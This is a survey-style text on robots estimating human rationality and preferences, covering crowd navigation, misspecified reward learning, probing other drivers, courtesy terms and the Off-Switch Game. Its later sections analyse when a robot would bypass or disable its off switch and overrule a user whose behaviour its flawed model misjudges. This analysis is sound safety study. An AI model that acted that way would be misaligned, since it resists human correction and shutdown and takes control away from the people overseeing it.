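Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues proposed this use of β for robots that share space with bystanders in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018). Their example is a small quadcopter crossing a room where someone is walking. Its human model assumes that the person takes the shortest path to a known goal, so any detour lowers β. The quadcopter considers about ten values of β and lets its belief drift slowly back towards equal probability for each, so old surprises gradually lose influence.

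The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter. They compared estimating β with fixing it at 10, which means always trusting the model, or at 0.05, which means hardly trusting it.

| What the person did | Distance from the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Walked straight to a known goal | similar for all three | similar for all three |
| Walked round a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about | largest with estimated β | shortest with estimated β |
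| Walked to two known goals, then an unknown one | similar for all three | several seconds shorter with estimated β |

Always keeping the robot's confidence in its model of the person low wasn't a safe default. At the spill, the quadcopter with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to the person than the one that estimated β.

Fisac and colleagues also offer a safety guarantee that combines two calculations. One sets a worst-case limit on how far the quadcopter can stray from its planned path, for example because of wind. The other estimates the probability that the person will be within the quadcopter's reach. This estimate is only as good as the human model, even when the robot estimates β. To save time, the calculation also counts only the risk at each path's most dangerous moment. A path with a 0.9% risk at each of three moments would pass a 1% limit, although its total risk could be as high as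 2.7%. Frequent replanning makes this less serious, because the quadcopter can still change course.

### Updating safety limits in traffic

Each time β changes, the robot must recompute where the person could go, which may take too long in traffic. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, do most of this computation in advance.

The method starts with Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts another driver's steering and acceleration as bell curves. In this version, β ranges from 1 down to 0.03. It falls when the driver does something to which the network had assigned a low probability, and the car then widens the bell curves by a factor of up to 5.8. A second neural network has already learned which positions a driver can reach within three seconds for many ranges of steering and acceleration, so on the road the car only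 has to query this network, which took 0.0037 seconds on average.

They simulated an automated car approaching a junction at 21 metres per second in two recorded traffic scenes. The table shows how far the car was from the stop line when it detected a possible collision.

| What the other driver did | With estimated β | Trusting Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|
| Made a U-turn from the rightmost lane | 52.5 m, stopped safely | 10.5 m, crashed |
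| Ran a stop sign | 47.8 m, stopped safely | 5.8 m, crashed |

At that speed, even braking at 10 metres per second squared, the hardest the car could manage, takes 22 metres.

Nakamura and Bansal chose these scenes because such manoeuvres are rare in the data, so the network was likely to predict them badly. They also tuned the lowest value of β by hand until the car was safe in both scenes without being overly cautious. Two scenes can't show how often the same settings would make a car brake for no reason. The safety assurance is also limited, because the calculation covers only the middle 7.5% of each bell curve, although it allows for the driver keeping up the most extreme of those actions for the full three seconds.

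### Several people with changing goals

*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses a graphics processor to make the calculation fast enough for several people. The robot simulates 8,192 copies of each person. For each copy, it draws a goal and a value of β from its current belief and simulates how a person with those values would walk. The places where the copies end up form the prediction. The robot updates its belief about both the goal and β after every movement it observes. When someone leaves a goal, it treats all the possibilities as equally likely again.

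Predicting one person's next ten steps took 0.008 seconds. This was 300 times as fast as ordinary Python code but only about 29 times as fast as compiled code, both run on a standard processor.

The researchers then tested a wheeled robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room where people walked to randomly assigned goals. With five people and 21 possible goals, the robot made 11 predictions a second and averaged 0.7 metres per second. With two people, eight possible goals and a different planner, it made 45 predictions a second and reached 1.1 metres per second.

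At first the robot was too cautious around several people, because the predictions covered most of the free floor. Low confidence makes this worse by widening each prediction. If each person's prediction covers a random 10% of the floor, five predictions together block about 41% of it, but at 30% each they block about 83%. A robot that widens its predictions after every surprise could become unable to move in a crowd.

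Lu and colleagues dealt with this by having the robot assume that people standing still won't suddenly walk off fast. This frees up space but leaves the robot least prepared for someone who finishes reading a message and walks off quickly. The robot had some near misses, which the researchers attribute to tracking errors and to people behaving differently from the model. People also often changed course because of the robot, which the model doesn't allow for. The test is good evidence that the predictions are fast enough for a busy room, but without a count of near misses it doesn't show how safe the robot is.

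Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, set the safety margin from the size of past prediction errors instead of relying on β as a general measure of confidence. For example, if 95% of predictions were within 40 centimetres of the person's true position, the robot could add a margin of 40 centimetres. Because people's movements depend on the robot's, the system simulates how people would respond to each plan, measures the prediction errors in that simulation and then plans again. In simulated crowds, the method balanced efficiency and social awareness well.

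*Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) instead gives the robot a second explanation for surprising behavior, which is that the person is unconcerned about danger. The robot estimates the probability of this and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action. This can produce a more precise prediction than a low β, which just brings all movements closer to equally likely. But it only helps if the person's behavior is surprising because they are unconcerned.

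### A push that the robot cannot explain

A robot working with a user has to decide how much to learn from them, as well as how to stay out of their way. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) is the founding work on this problem and builds on the quadcopter research. In its example, a person pushes away a robot arm that is carrying a cup too close to their body. The robot's model includes distance to the table but not distance to the person. The push also lowers the arm, so an ordinary learning robot concludes that the person wants the cup nearer the table.

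To test that explanation, the robot calculates the easiest push that would have lowered the arm by the same amount. Someone who only wanted the cup lower would have pushed more or less straight down. The robot then estimates β from the wasted effort:

β = k / (2 × (effort of the actual push − effort of the easiest push))

Effort is the square of the force, and k is the number of independent directions in which the person can push. Suppose the person can push only down and sideways, so k is 2. If they push with a force of 1 downwards and 0.2 sideways, the effort is 1.04, compared with 1 for the easiest push, so β is 25. If the sideways force is 3 instead, the effort is 10 and β is 0.11.

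The robot converts β into a probability q that the push was about a feature it knows. To calibrate this step, the researchers had 12 people correct a robot arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. They then calculated β as if the robot knew only some of these features. It was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). In simplified form, the robot updates each weight like this:

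new θ = old θ + α × q × (change in the feature)

Here α sets the normal speed of learning. If q is 0.1, the robot learns a tenth as much as usual, and if q is 0, it ignores the push.

In the main user study, 12 other people each taught one robot with a fixed β and one that estimated β. The robot arm carried a cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. For each fault, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other.

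When the robot's model lacked the feature, estimating β brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to the target (p = 0.001). When the model included the feature, estimating β made no significant difference, so the extra caution did no detectable harm. Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because a robot that ignores a correction to the cup's angle avoids learning something false but still holds the cup at the wrong angle.

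The researchers showed participants the movement they were supposed to teach. This made the results easier to compare, but it meant the study didn't test the method on people's own preferences.

### When the warning fails

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to whole demonstrations. The robot considered 19 sets of weights, all scaled to the same overall size, and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table.

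The robot had a feature for distance to a laptop but none for distance to the person's body. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When people tried to keep the cup away from their own body, the robot's confidence was low for every set of weights.

The warning sometimes failed when the person started from a different position. Some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot became confident that the person was trying to avoid the laptop. Other people took paths that did not avoid the laptop, and those demonstrations did produce low confidence. The robot may therefore need to see a person in several different situations before it detects that a feature is missing.

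A robot can also wrongly conclude that its model does not fit. The robot's model included distance to the table, and by its formula the best way to keep the cup close was to lower it at once and then move it just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, so by that standard their demonstrations looked poor. A single demonstration didn't clearly identify the right weights, but all 12 together did.

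Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. A low β could mean that the user cares about noise, plans only a few minutes ahead, has an unsteady hand or barely cares about the outcome. These people need different responses from the robot, but it can't distinguish them by β alone.

A capable person with unusual goals can look exactly like someone who acts at random. Suppose a user always picks the quieter route, which matches Ben's preference half the time and Ann's the other half. A robot that only considers time and clearance would see these choices as random and estimate a β near 0, even though the user never makes a mistake.

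Repeated patterns could help the robot tell whether a person is clumsy or is avoiding something missing from its model. A clumsy walker strays in different directions, but if several people swerve at the same place, there is probably something on the floor. Estimating β alone doesn't reveal this, because it reduces each surprise to a single number and discards the direction of the swerve.

Adding more features in advance may also make the warning less reliable. With a large enough hypothesis space, the robot can almost always find some reward function that explains a single demonstration, so it will treat a missing feature as slight noise. Bobu and colleagues expect that the robot will then need many more demonstrations, in more varied situations, to detect that a feature is missing.

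### Asking about a neglected feature

When its confidence is low, a robot can stop and ask the person what they mean. Bobu and colleagues suggest this for shared tasks such as carrying an object together. For a robot that works close to someone and receives occasional corrections, they suggest it may be appropriate to ignore a correction it can't explain and carry on. That is reasonable if the original plan was acceptable, but if a person pushes the arm away because it is about to hit them, the robot needs to move, even if it learns nothing from the push.

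Asking is easier if the robot can identify what it is unsure about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the single β with a separate β for each feature. Suppose that in five demonstrations a user always keeps a cup about 10 centimetres above the table, while its distance from a laptop ranges from 15 to 60 centimetres. The user evidently cares about height. The distance from the laptop may not matter to them, or they may have been concentrating too much on height to think about the laptop.

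The robot compares the variation in each feature with what it would expect if the person were paying attention to that feature and if they weren't. It then names the neglected feature and asks for more demonstrations. It gives that feature a high β in the new demonstrations and a low one in the old ones, so that it doesn't mistake the earlier neglect for indifference.

In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations improved the learned reward function by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible scores. The reward function got worse by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned. The improvement is small and depended on the robot always naming the right feature, which the researchers ensured.

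A user who struggled to demonstrate something may not want to try again. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) instead has the robot request comparisons between two motions. The robot keeps what it has learned about the well-taught features, discards its beliefs about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Most of its uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain targets them. In simulations, this improved the robot's choices by 13% on average after five questions, compared with keeping the original belief.

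In a study with 12 people, revising the belief and naming the neglected feature each improved what the robot learned (p < 0.001 for both), and the two worked especially well together. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8, compared with 31.7 in an earlier group that gave demonstrations, but overall workload was not significantly lower.

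If a user focuses on one feature, such as distance from the laptop, their answers won't show how much of that distance they would give up to keep the cup low. In simulations with one neglected feature, the robot's performance with guidance focused on a single feature peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant said they weren't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

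### Adding a feature the robot never had

Both methods require the neglected feature to be on the robot's list already. They would help with a laptop that the user forgot about, but not with noise if the robot cannot represent it. FLEX, which edits its feature list in response to spoken corrections, could add noise once the user mentions it, but the robot would also need a microphone or some other way to measure it.

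β could then help to test the new feature. Suppose the robot has stored 100 of the user's choices, and the user picked the quieter route in 95 of them. With only time and clearance to go on, the robot estimated a β near 0. If it adds noise as a feature and gives the quieter route an advantage of 1 unit, its estimate of β rises to about 2.9. If β had stayed near 0, the robot would have had reason to doubt the explanation and ask again.

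A rise in β doesn't prove that a new feature matters to the person, because a robot that keeps adding features will eventually find one that matches past choices by chance. The robot should therefore check the feature on choices it hasn't used yet. Bobu and colleagues also suggest switching to a larger hypothesis space only when confidence is low for every set of weights. This would save data and computation for users whom the simple model already fits. For other users, the robot would need more data to learn from the larger space, and one push provides very little.

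## Choosing actions while the person's preferences are still uncertain

A car that assigns a 60% probability to a driver being prosocial still has to decide whether to merge. In the merge example, waiting has a penalty of 3, and going has an average penalty of 1 in front of a prosocial driver and 16 in front of a self-interested one. The car could treat the most likely type as certain, average the penalties over both types weighted by their probabilities, or guard against the worst plausible type, for example by preparing for any type with a probability of at least 5%.

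| Belief that the driver is prosocial | Most likely type | Average over types | Worst plausible type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | waits (3) | waits (3) | waits (3) |
| 60% | goes (7) | waits (3) | waits (3) |
| 90% | goes (2.5) | goes (2.5) | waits (3) |
| 97% | goes (1.45) | goes (1.45) | goes (1.45) |

The figures in brackets are the resulting average penalties. Acting on the most likely type does badly at 60% because it ignores how much worse one mistake is than the other. This approach can also be too cautious. If the lane is about to end and waiting has a penalty of 12, a car with 40% confidence will wait, even though going has an average penalty of only 10.

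Averaging gives the lowest penalty of the three if the belief is accurate. If the car's 90% should be 70%, going has an average penalty of 5.5, and the car that guards against the worst type does better by waiting. But a cautious enough car will freeze nearly every time, because it can't rule out a driver who won't yield.

Averaging over types is different from planning for an average type. For example, if an oncoming car may go straight or turn left, the average of its two possible destinations is a point between them, where the car won't go in either case.

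### Paying to find out

The car can also act in order to learn. Suppose it edges towards the gap, which has a penalty of 0.3 in lost time and comfort. Prosocial drivers respond by slowing down with probability 0.95 and self-interested ones with probability 0.05. Starting from even odds, the belief rises to 95% if the driver slows, and going then has an average penalty of 1.75. If the driver doesn't slow, the belief falls to 5% and the car waits, for a penalty of 3. Each happens half the time, so

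average penalty = 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.75 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.68

This beats waiting, at 3. The value of the information is the drop in penalty before paying for the probe, which is 0.625.

Watching the driver for a second, as the car did earlier, only raises the belief to 78% or lowers it to 27%. The car should wait either way, so this signal has no value, even though it contains information in the technical sense.

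| Signal | Information | Value for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for one second | 0.19 bits | 0 |
| Watching for two seconds | 0.34 bits | 0.23 |
| Edging forward | 0.71 bits | 0.625, less the 0.3 it costs |

Two worthless seconds of watching are together worth something, which a car that looks only one signal ahead would never discover.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) handles such cases by planning over beliefs. The hidden part of the state is the driver's type, and the lowest average penalty C from a belief b is

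C(b) = min over actions of [immediate penalty + average of C(b′) over what the car may observe]

Here b′ is the belief after the observation. Edging forward earns no immediate reward, so all its value comes from the second term. The formula needs no separate reward for curiosity. In this example, the best action is to edge forward when the belief is between about 37% and 97%, to wait when it is lower, and to go immediately when it is higher.

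The calculation depends on how accurate the assumed responses are. A self-interested driver may also brake when a car starts to move over, to avoid a crash. If 30% of them do so and the car still assumes 5%, its average penalty rises to 4.3, and it would have done better to wait.

### Nudging into a lane

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) introduced this kind of probing to automated driving in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*. Their car plans actions that will make its estimate of a person's internal state clearer, such as nudging into a driver's lane to test their driving style, whereas most earlier methods updated the estimate by watching people passively. In simulation and in a user study, they found that probing estimated people's internal state significantly better than passive observation.

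Some preferences become visible only when the robot acts. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) simulates a driver who wants to travel at 25 metres per second but is following an automated car doing 20. If the automated car only watches, the driver appears to prefer about 20. The probing car alternates five seconds of watching with five seconds of actions chosen to change its belief as much as possible. After 50 seconds, its best estimate of the driver's preferred speed was 23.56 metres per second, compared with 19.86 for the passive car. The simulated driver followed a standard traffic formula, so the result shows that the method can uncover a hidden preferred speed, but doesn't show that people would respond as predictably.

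Choosing actions by how much they change the robot's beliefs is different from solving a POMDP. In the merge example, if the penalty for waiting is only 0.5, the car should wait for every type of driver, so nothing it learns about the driver can change its decision. Edging forward would still yield 0.71 bits of information. A car that seeks information for its own sake may therefore probe drivers to learn things it cannot use.

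### A hidden willingness to yield

Full POMDP planning is hard to compute. In *Interaction-Aware Behavior Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Validated with Real Traffic Data*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) have their car choose each second from nine actions (three accelerations combined with three sideways speeds) and plan ten seconds ahead. That makes about 3.5 billion sequences, before counting what other drivers might do. They use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates only a sample of possible futures, mostly the promising ones.

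The hidden state is whether the driver behind the gap is willing to yield. A classifier trained on real traffic estimates the probability of this from the cars' speeds and positions. If the probability exceeds 85%, the planner predicts the driver's behavior with a model fitted to 115 recorded merges in which the merging car got in ahead. Otherwise, it uses a model fitted to 75 merges in which the car had to merge behind. The problem is formulated as a POMDP, but the planner reduces the probability to a yes or a no. This resembles acting on the most likely type with a cautious threshold, and it leaves little room to value an action for what it would reveal about the driver.

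In simulation, the car merged successfully in 497 of 500 trials with the learned driver model, compared with 437 for a standard model with settings taken from earlier literature. Both versions used the same planner, so the gain comes from the driver model. However, the comparison favored the learned model, because the simulated drivers followed that same model.

On 200 merges from recorded traffic, the planner found a collision-free path in 190. The other cars followed their recorded paths, so they could not brake for the automated car or close the gap on it. A 5% failure rate would be alarming on a road, but drivers who could react might have made room in some of the ten failed merges. They might also have changed the outcome of some of the 190 successes.

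### Inferring several people's aims at once

When several people share a road, each person's behaviour depends on what the others want. Game-theoretic planners start from everyone's objectives and compute an equilibrium. An inverse game infers the objectives that would explain observed behaviour. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which returns the single set of objectives that fits best and ignores how common those objectives are.

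In *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead use a neural network to infer a distribution over the other driver's possible goals from the last 15 steps of movement. During training, a game solver computes how both cars would move if each goal were the true one, and training adjusts the network until these movements match the recorded ones. The recordings don't need to be labeled with drivers' true goals. On the road, the network can draw 1,000 possible goals in about 7 milliseconds without running the solver.

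They tested this at a simulated junction where an oncoming driver either turned left across the car's path or went straight on, with equal probability. The table gives collision rates for the left turns. A "collision" means that the two cars came closer together than in any trial where the car was given the other driver's goal.

| How the car chose its plan | Other driver arrived first | Automated car arrived first |
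|---|---|---|
| Averaged over its belief | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| Acted on the most likely goal | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum likelihood, random starting guess | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Maximum likelihood, starting guess from the learned prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| Learned prior only, never updated | 17.83% | 7.59% |

Maximum likelihood did little better than ignoring the other driver's behaviour. Before a driver reaches the junction, almost any goal explains their movement equally well, so the method picks one almost arbitrarily and the car commits to it. Averaging and acting on the most likely goal performed much more similarly. The percentages in the first column match 0, 1 and 22 collisions in 129 trials, so these two methods may differ there by a single trial. The second column is better evidence for averaging. When the automated car arrived first, averaging was also more efficient, because a car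 that committed to one goal sometimes entered the junction at the same time as the other driver and both had to brake. When the other driver went straight on, acting on the most likely goal was slightly quicker.

These figures first appeared in a 2024 conference paper, and the 2026 work adds camera images. In trials where the other driver arrived first and turned left, the collision rate was 0.0% with images and 1.57% without. But Jain and colleagues made every blue car turn left and every red car go straight, so the color in an image immediately showed which way the car would go. They compare the color to a turn signal, which is a fair comparison if drivers use their signals.

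A further simulation, with one car behind another, shows how inference can reflect uncertainty when faced with the problem that misled Wang's passive car. When the front car was slower, the inferred distribution over the rear driver's preferred speed stayed broad, with two peaks, close to what the network had learned about drivers in general. When the rear driver could choose a speed freely, the distribution narrowed around the correct speed.

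Knowing what people want doesn't determine exactly what they will do. In *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models*, Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2025) therefore treat each observed path as one draw from a distribution of paths the person might have taken. Their robot learned this distribution from fewer than 100 demonstrations. When it crossed paths with four simulated agents, it chose actions about as safe as those it would have chosen with the true model of the game.

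In *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026) address crowded scenes with a neural network that estimates one set of preference weights per vehicle from a second of movement and, if available, a map. The planner stays close to behaviour learned from demonstrations when others are near, and optimises more freely when they are far away. The table shows the number of collisions across 50 simulated trials.

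| Method | 2 agents swapping places | 4 agents | 20 agents | 5-vehicle ramp merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Same method, fixed closeness to demonstrations | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| KLGame, an earlier method | 0 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Game solver that fixes whole paths in advance | 0 | 6 | 15 | 3 |
| Constant-velocity prediction, then planning | 0 | 2 | 12 | 6 |

With two agents, predicting that the other agent would keep its speed and direction was as safe as any of the game-theoretic methods. Modelling people's objectives shows an advantage only in busier scenes, and that advantage is uncertain. In the ramp merge, a difference of two or three collisions in 50 trials could easily be chance, although a difference of six probably isn't. A method with no collisions in 50 trials could still have a true collision rate of several per cent.

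### The drivers who never agreed to a test

The penalty of 0.3 for edging forward covers only the car. Another driver on the motorway may have to brake when the car edges towards them. That driver never agreed to take part and can't opt out, whereas people who join a user study have given their consent and a robot's user can decline to answer a question.

When a merging car moves closer to another driver to see how they react, it can't tell a selfish driver from one looking at a phone, because neither reacts. The people who don't react are also the ones most at risk, since they may not be watching. A company running thousands of cars would repeat this test constantly, so even a small chance of startling someone into a swerve would add up.

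If the nudge imposes an average penalty of 0.5 on the driver, it does more harm than good, because the car gains only 0.325 overall. A car that weighted the driver's loss at more than 65% of its own would not nudge, even before counting the driver's loss from the merge itself.

Probing still has some merit. Human drivers edge forward too, and most people read it as a request. A car that never shows its intention may hold up everyone behind it while it waits for a gap that another driver would gladly have opened. The objection to probing is strongest when the probe is riskier than it needs to be. A turn signal can reveal much the same information as a nudge at almost no risk, so a designer could have the car signal first, and nudge only if the other driver's response could change its decision and that driver would have room to respond late.

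Wang's simulated car also acts on what it learns in a way that drivers may not welcome. If it infers that the driver behind wants to travel faster than about 23 metres per second, it brakes in front of them until they change lanes. Wang and colleagues present this as helping a fast driver into a better lane.

### How much weight the robot should give to others

The car can count the driver's loss of 0.5 only if it gives some weight to other people's losses, and that weight is in effect a social value orientation (SVO) of its own. Estimating the driver's SVO doesn't determine what the car's should be.

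Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, noticed that planners were becoming aggressive as they got better at predicting people's responses. A car that knows a driver will brake has every reason to cut in, unless the braking counts against it. They add a courtesy term to the car's penalty:

total = car's own penalty + λ × max(0, driver's penalty under the car's plan − driver's penalty in a comparison case)

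The number λ sets how courteous the car is. The formula penalizes the car for making the driver worse off than in the comparison case but doesn't reward it for making them better off, whereas the SVO formula rewards any gain to the other person. If the formula counted the driver's whole penalty instead, it would also penalize the car for delays it didn't cause, which Sun's team feared would make the car too conservative.

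The comparison case can be a road without the car, a road where the car does everything it can to help, or a road where the car carries on as before. For example, a driver may be waiting to turn right onto a road where the car is approaching. The driver's penalty is 0 if the way is clear and 4 if they must wait, and the car's penalty for slowing down is 2. Under the first two comparisons, the car makes the driver 4 worse off by carrying on, so with λ = 1 it slows down. Under the third, the car makes the driver no worse off, because they would have waited anyway, so it goes first. Simulations by Sun's team produced the same pattern. Choosing the comparison amounts to deciding who was entitled to the road, and this choice can matter as much as λ.

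Sun's team learned penalties from 100 human lane changes on a Californian highway, with and without the courtesy term, and tested them on 53 others. The version with courtesy produced paths significantly closer to those the drivers took. Drivers may care about inconveniencing others, but leaving a bigger gap also protects a driver from a rear-end collision, so the courtesy term could partly reflect that caution. Sun's team adds that λ is hard to set, and that copying it from human drivers may not give the behaviour we want from cars.

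A high λ can produce strange behaviour. In one simulation, the automated car was courteous to one driver but not to the car behind it. It reversed to block that car so the favoured driver could pass undisturbed.

In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) trained groups of simulated automated cars that all had the same SVO angle. They report that traffic was safer and flowed better when the angle lay between pure egoism and pure altruism. It isn't surprising that egoism did worse, since they designed the merge so that it could succeed only if several automated cars cooperated. A purely altruistic car, at 90°, gives its own progress no weight, so two such cars at a junction could keep yielding to each other. The best angle also depends on what the designer measures. A late passenger might choose a different angle from a traffic planner.

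Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, also argue that neither extreme is best. They doubt that a car should try to estimate the other driver's SVO, which they consider almost impossible in a short encounter. They instead train their cars among aggressive, moderate and conservative simulated drivers, and a separate check rejects any action that would soon lead to a collision. Schwarting's results suggest that estimating SVO during a merge does improve predictions, so "almost impossible" is too strong. But the useful evidence tends to arrive late, and a car needs an acceptable way to behave until then.

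### Letting the person decide

A robot that works for someone can also announce its plan and let the person stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot whose goal is to serve a person has reason to leave its off switch working.

The robot in their game is considering an action worth U to the person, and doesn't know U. It can act at once and bypass the switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. A perfectly rational person allows the action only when U is positive, so the three options are worth

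- acting: E[U], the average of U over the robot's belief
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

Waiting is never worse than the other two options, because it keeps all the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The advantage is again the value of information, since the person's decision reveals whether U is positive or negative.

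A tidying robot is about to throw out a pile of papers and is 80% sure that the user wants them gone. Throwing them out is worth 2 if the user wants them gone and −5 if the user needs them, so the expected value of acting now is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6. Waiting for a perfectly rational user to approve or stop the action is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the robot should wait.

Real users press the wrong button sometimes. If the Boltzmann-rational model describes them, they allow the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). (The game's authors define β the other way round, as a measure of unreliability.)

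| Belief that the user wants the papers gone | Acting | Waiting, β = 5 | Waiting, β = 1 | Waiting, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.60 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 0.50 |
| 98% | 1.86 | 1.96 | 1.73 | 1.04 |

At 80%, the robot waits for a user with a β of 1 but not for one with a β of 0.1. At 98%, it waits for neither. Even the user with a β of 1 would wrongly stop it 12% of the time when the papers are rubbish, which outweighs the small chance that they would save something they need. The lowest β at which the robot waits rises from about 0.15 at 80% to about 1.5 at 98%.

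Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a belief that follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × (average rate at which the chance of permission rises with U) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions follow what is good for them. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the switch went off at random, as in a lightning strike. If the person's decisions are unrelated to U, the first term is zero and the robot has no reason to wait.

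Sometimes that is the right conclusion. The paper's example is an automated car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where giving the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible. But the same formula that justifies ignoring a toddler could also justify ignoring an adult whom the robot has misjudged.

### The human model inside the safety argument

How readily the robot lets a person stop it depends on its estimates of what the person wants and how reliably they choose. Both estimates come from its model of the person, and earlier examples show how each can go wrong.

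A misspecified robot can become almost certain of the wrong weights, as happened with the robot whose model included only Ann's and Ben's. σ² is then close to zero, and so is the benefit of waiting. As a result, the robot would resist correction most firmly when its model of the person was wrong.

A robot that estimates β can make the opposite mistake. If its model leaves out noise, it may assign a β near 0 to a user who cares about noise. That estimate is sensible for deciding how much to learn from the user. But if the robot also used it to decide whether to respect the stop button, it would value waiting in the papers example at only 0.3, against 0.6 for acting. It would then have reason to overrule a careful user because its model lacked a feature.

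Designers can't solve this by making the robot uncertain about everything. In Hadfield-Menell's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from. A robot that asks before every small step may also tire its user and make their answers less reliable.

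The game has only one decision, and the robot can learn about U only from the person's response. Hadfield-Menell's team points out that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. They left the effects of a wrong model of the person to later work.

For a robot arm in a kitchen, the safest design is probably a button that cuts the power regardless of what the robot has inferred. The game matters more for robots that can get around such a button, and for milder interventions such as a push or a spoken "stop", where software has to interpret the person's intent. In these cases, a designer could set a minimum β for any attempt to stop the robot, however erratic the user's other choices look. The robot would then sometimes stop unnecessarily, which is a minor drawback for most household tasks.

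## When people and robots change each other

A robot that estimates a driver's social value orientation or a user's weights usually assumes that these stay the same while it learns. But a driver who let an automated car merge last week might close the gap today. The driver may have learned that the car backs off when challenged, in which case they want the same things as before but expect the car to behave differently. Or they may have become less willing to help, perhaps because the car never lets anyone in. The car can't tell which of these happened from one closed gap. It could also try to change the driver's attitude, for example by letting them in today so that they are more generous tomorrow.

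### Guiding people who are willing to switch

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) studies a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. The job goes better if the robot faces the door, because its sensor then has a clear view, but a person who doesn't know this may prefer the opposite. If the two turn the table in different directions, it doesn't move.

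The robot estimates the person's adaptability, α, which is the probability that they switch to the robot's plan after seeing it. It starts by treating five values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so it expects a 50% chance of a switch. Each time the person sticks to their own plan, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update its belief, weighting each value by 1 − α. One refusal lowers the expected chance of a switch to 25%, and a second lowers it to 17%. The robot uses this belief to plan, as in a POMDP, keeping to its own, better plan while the person still seems likely to switch and otherwise following theirs.

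In an online experiment with 69 people, the researchers made the worse plan look quicker and kept only participants who initially preferred it. Of those who worked with the adaptive robot, 57% ended up using the better plan, compared with 26% of those whose robot learned their preference by swapping roles with them (p = 0.036). A third robot always insisted on the better plan. Everyone gave in to it because they couldn't finish the task otherwise, but they rated it less trustworthy than the adaptive robot (p = 0.048).

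The participants were also learning about the robot. In a later experiment, 58 people carried the table and then met the same robot in a hallway, where they had to pass on opposite sides. Of those who had refused to switch while carrying the table, 79% refused again in the hallway, and some explained that they expected the robot to give way as it had before. Only half of those who had switched did so again. People's willingness to adapt therefore depends partly on what they expect of the robot. Stubborn people had learned that stubbornness works because the robot gave way to them, much as pedestrians may learn to step out in front of a car that always brakes.

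When 43 people repeated the table task, those who had kept to their own plan trusted the robot more after it went along with them, but only 13% of them switched to its plan the next time.

A robot can also influence what people learn about it. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models how people gradually discover a robot's abilities. The robot chooses between showing what it can do and taking the best action given what the person already knows. Teams performed better with this robot than with robots that assumed people adapt completely.

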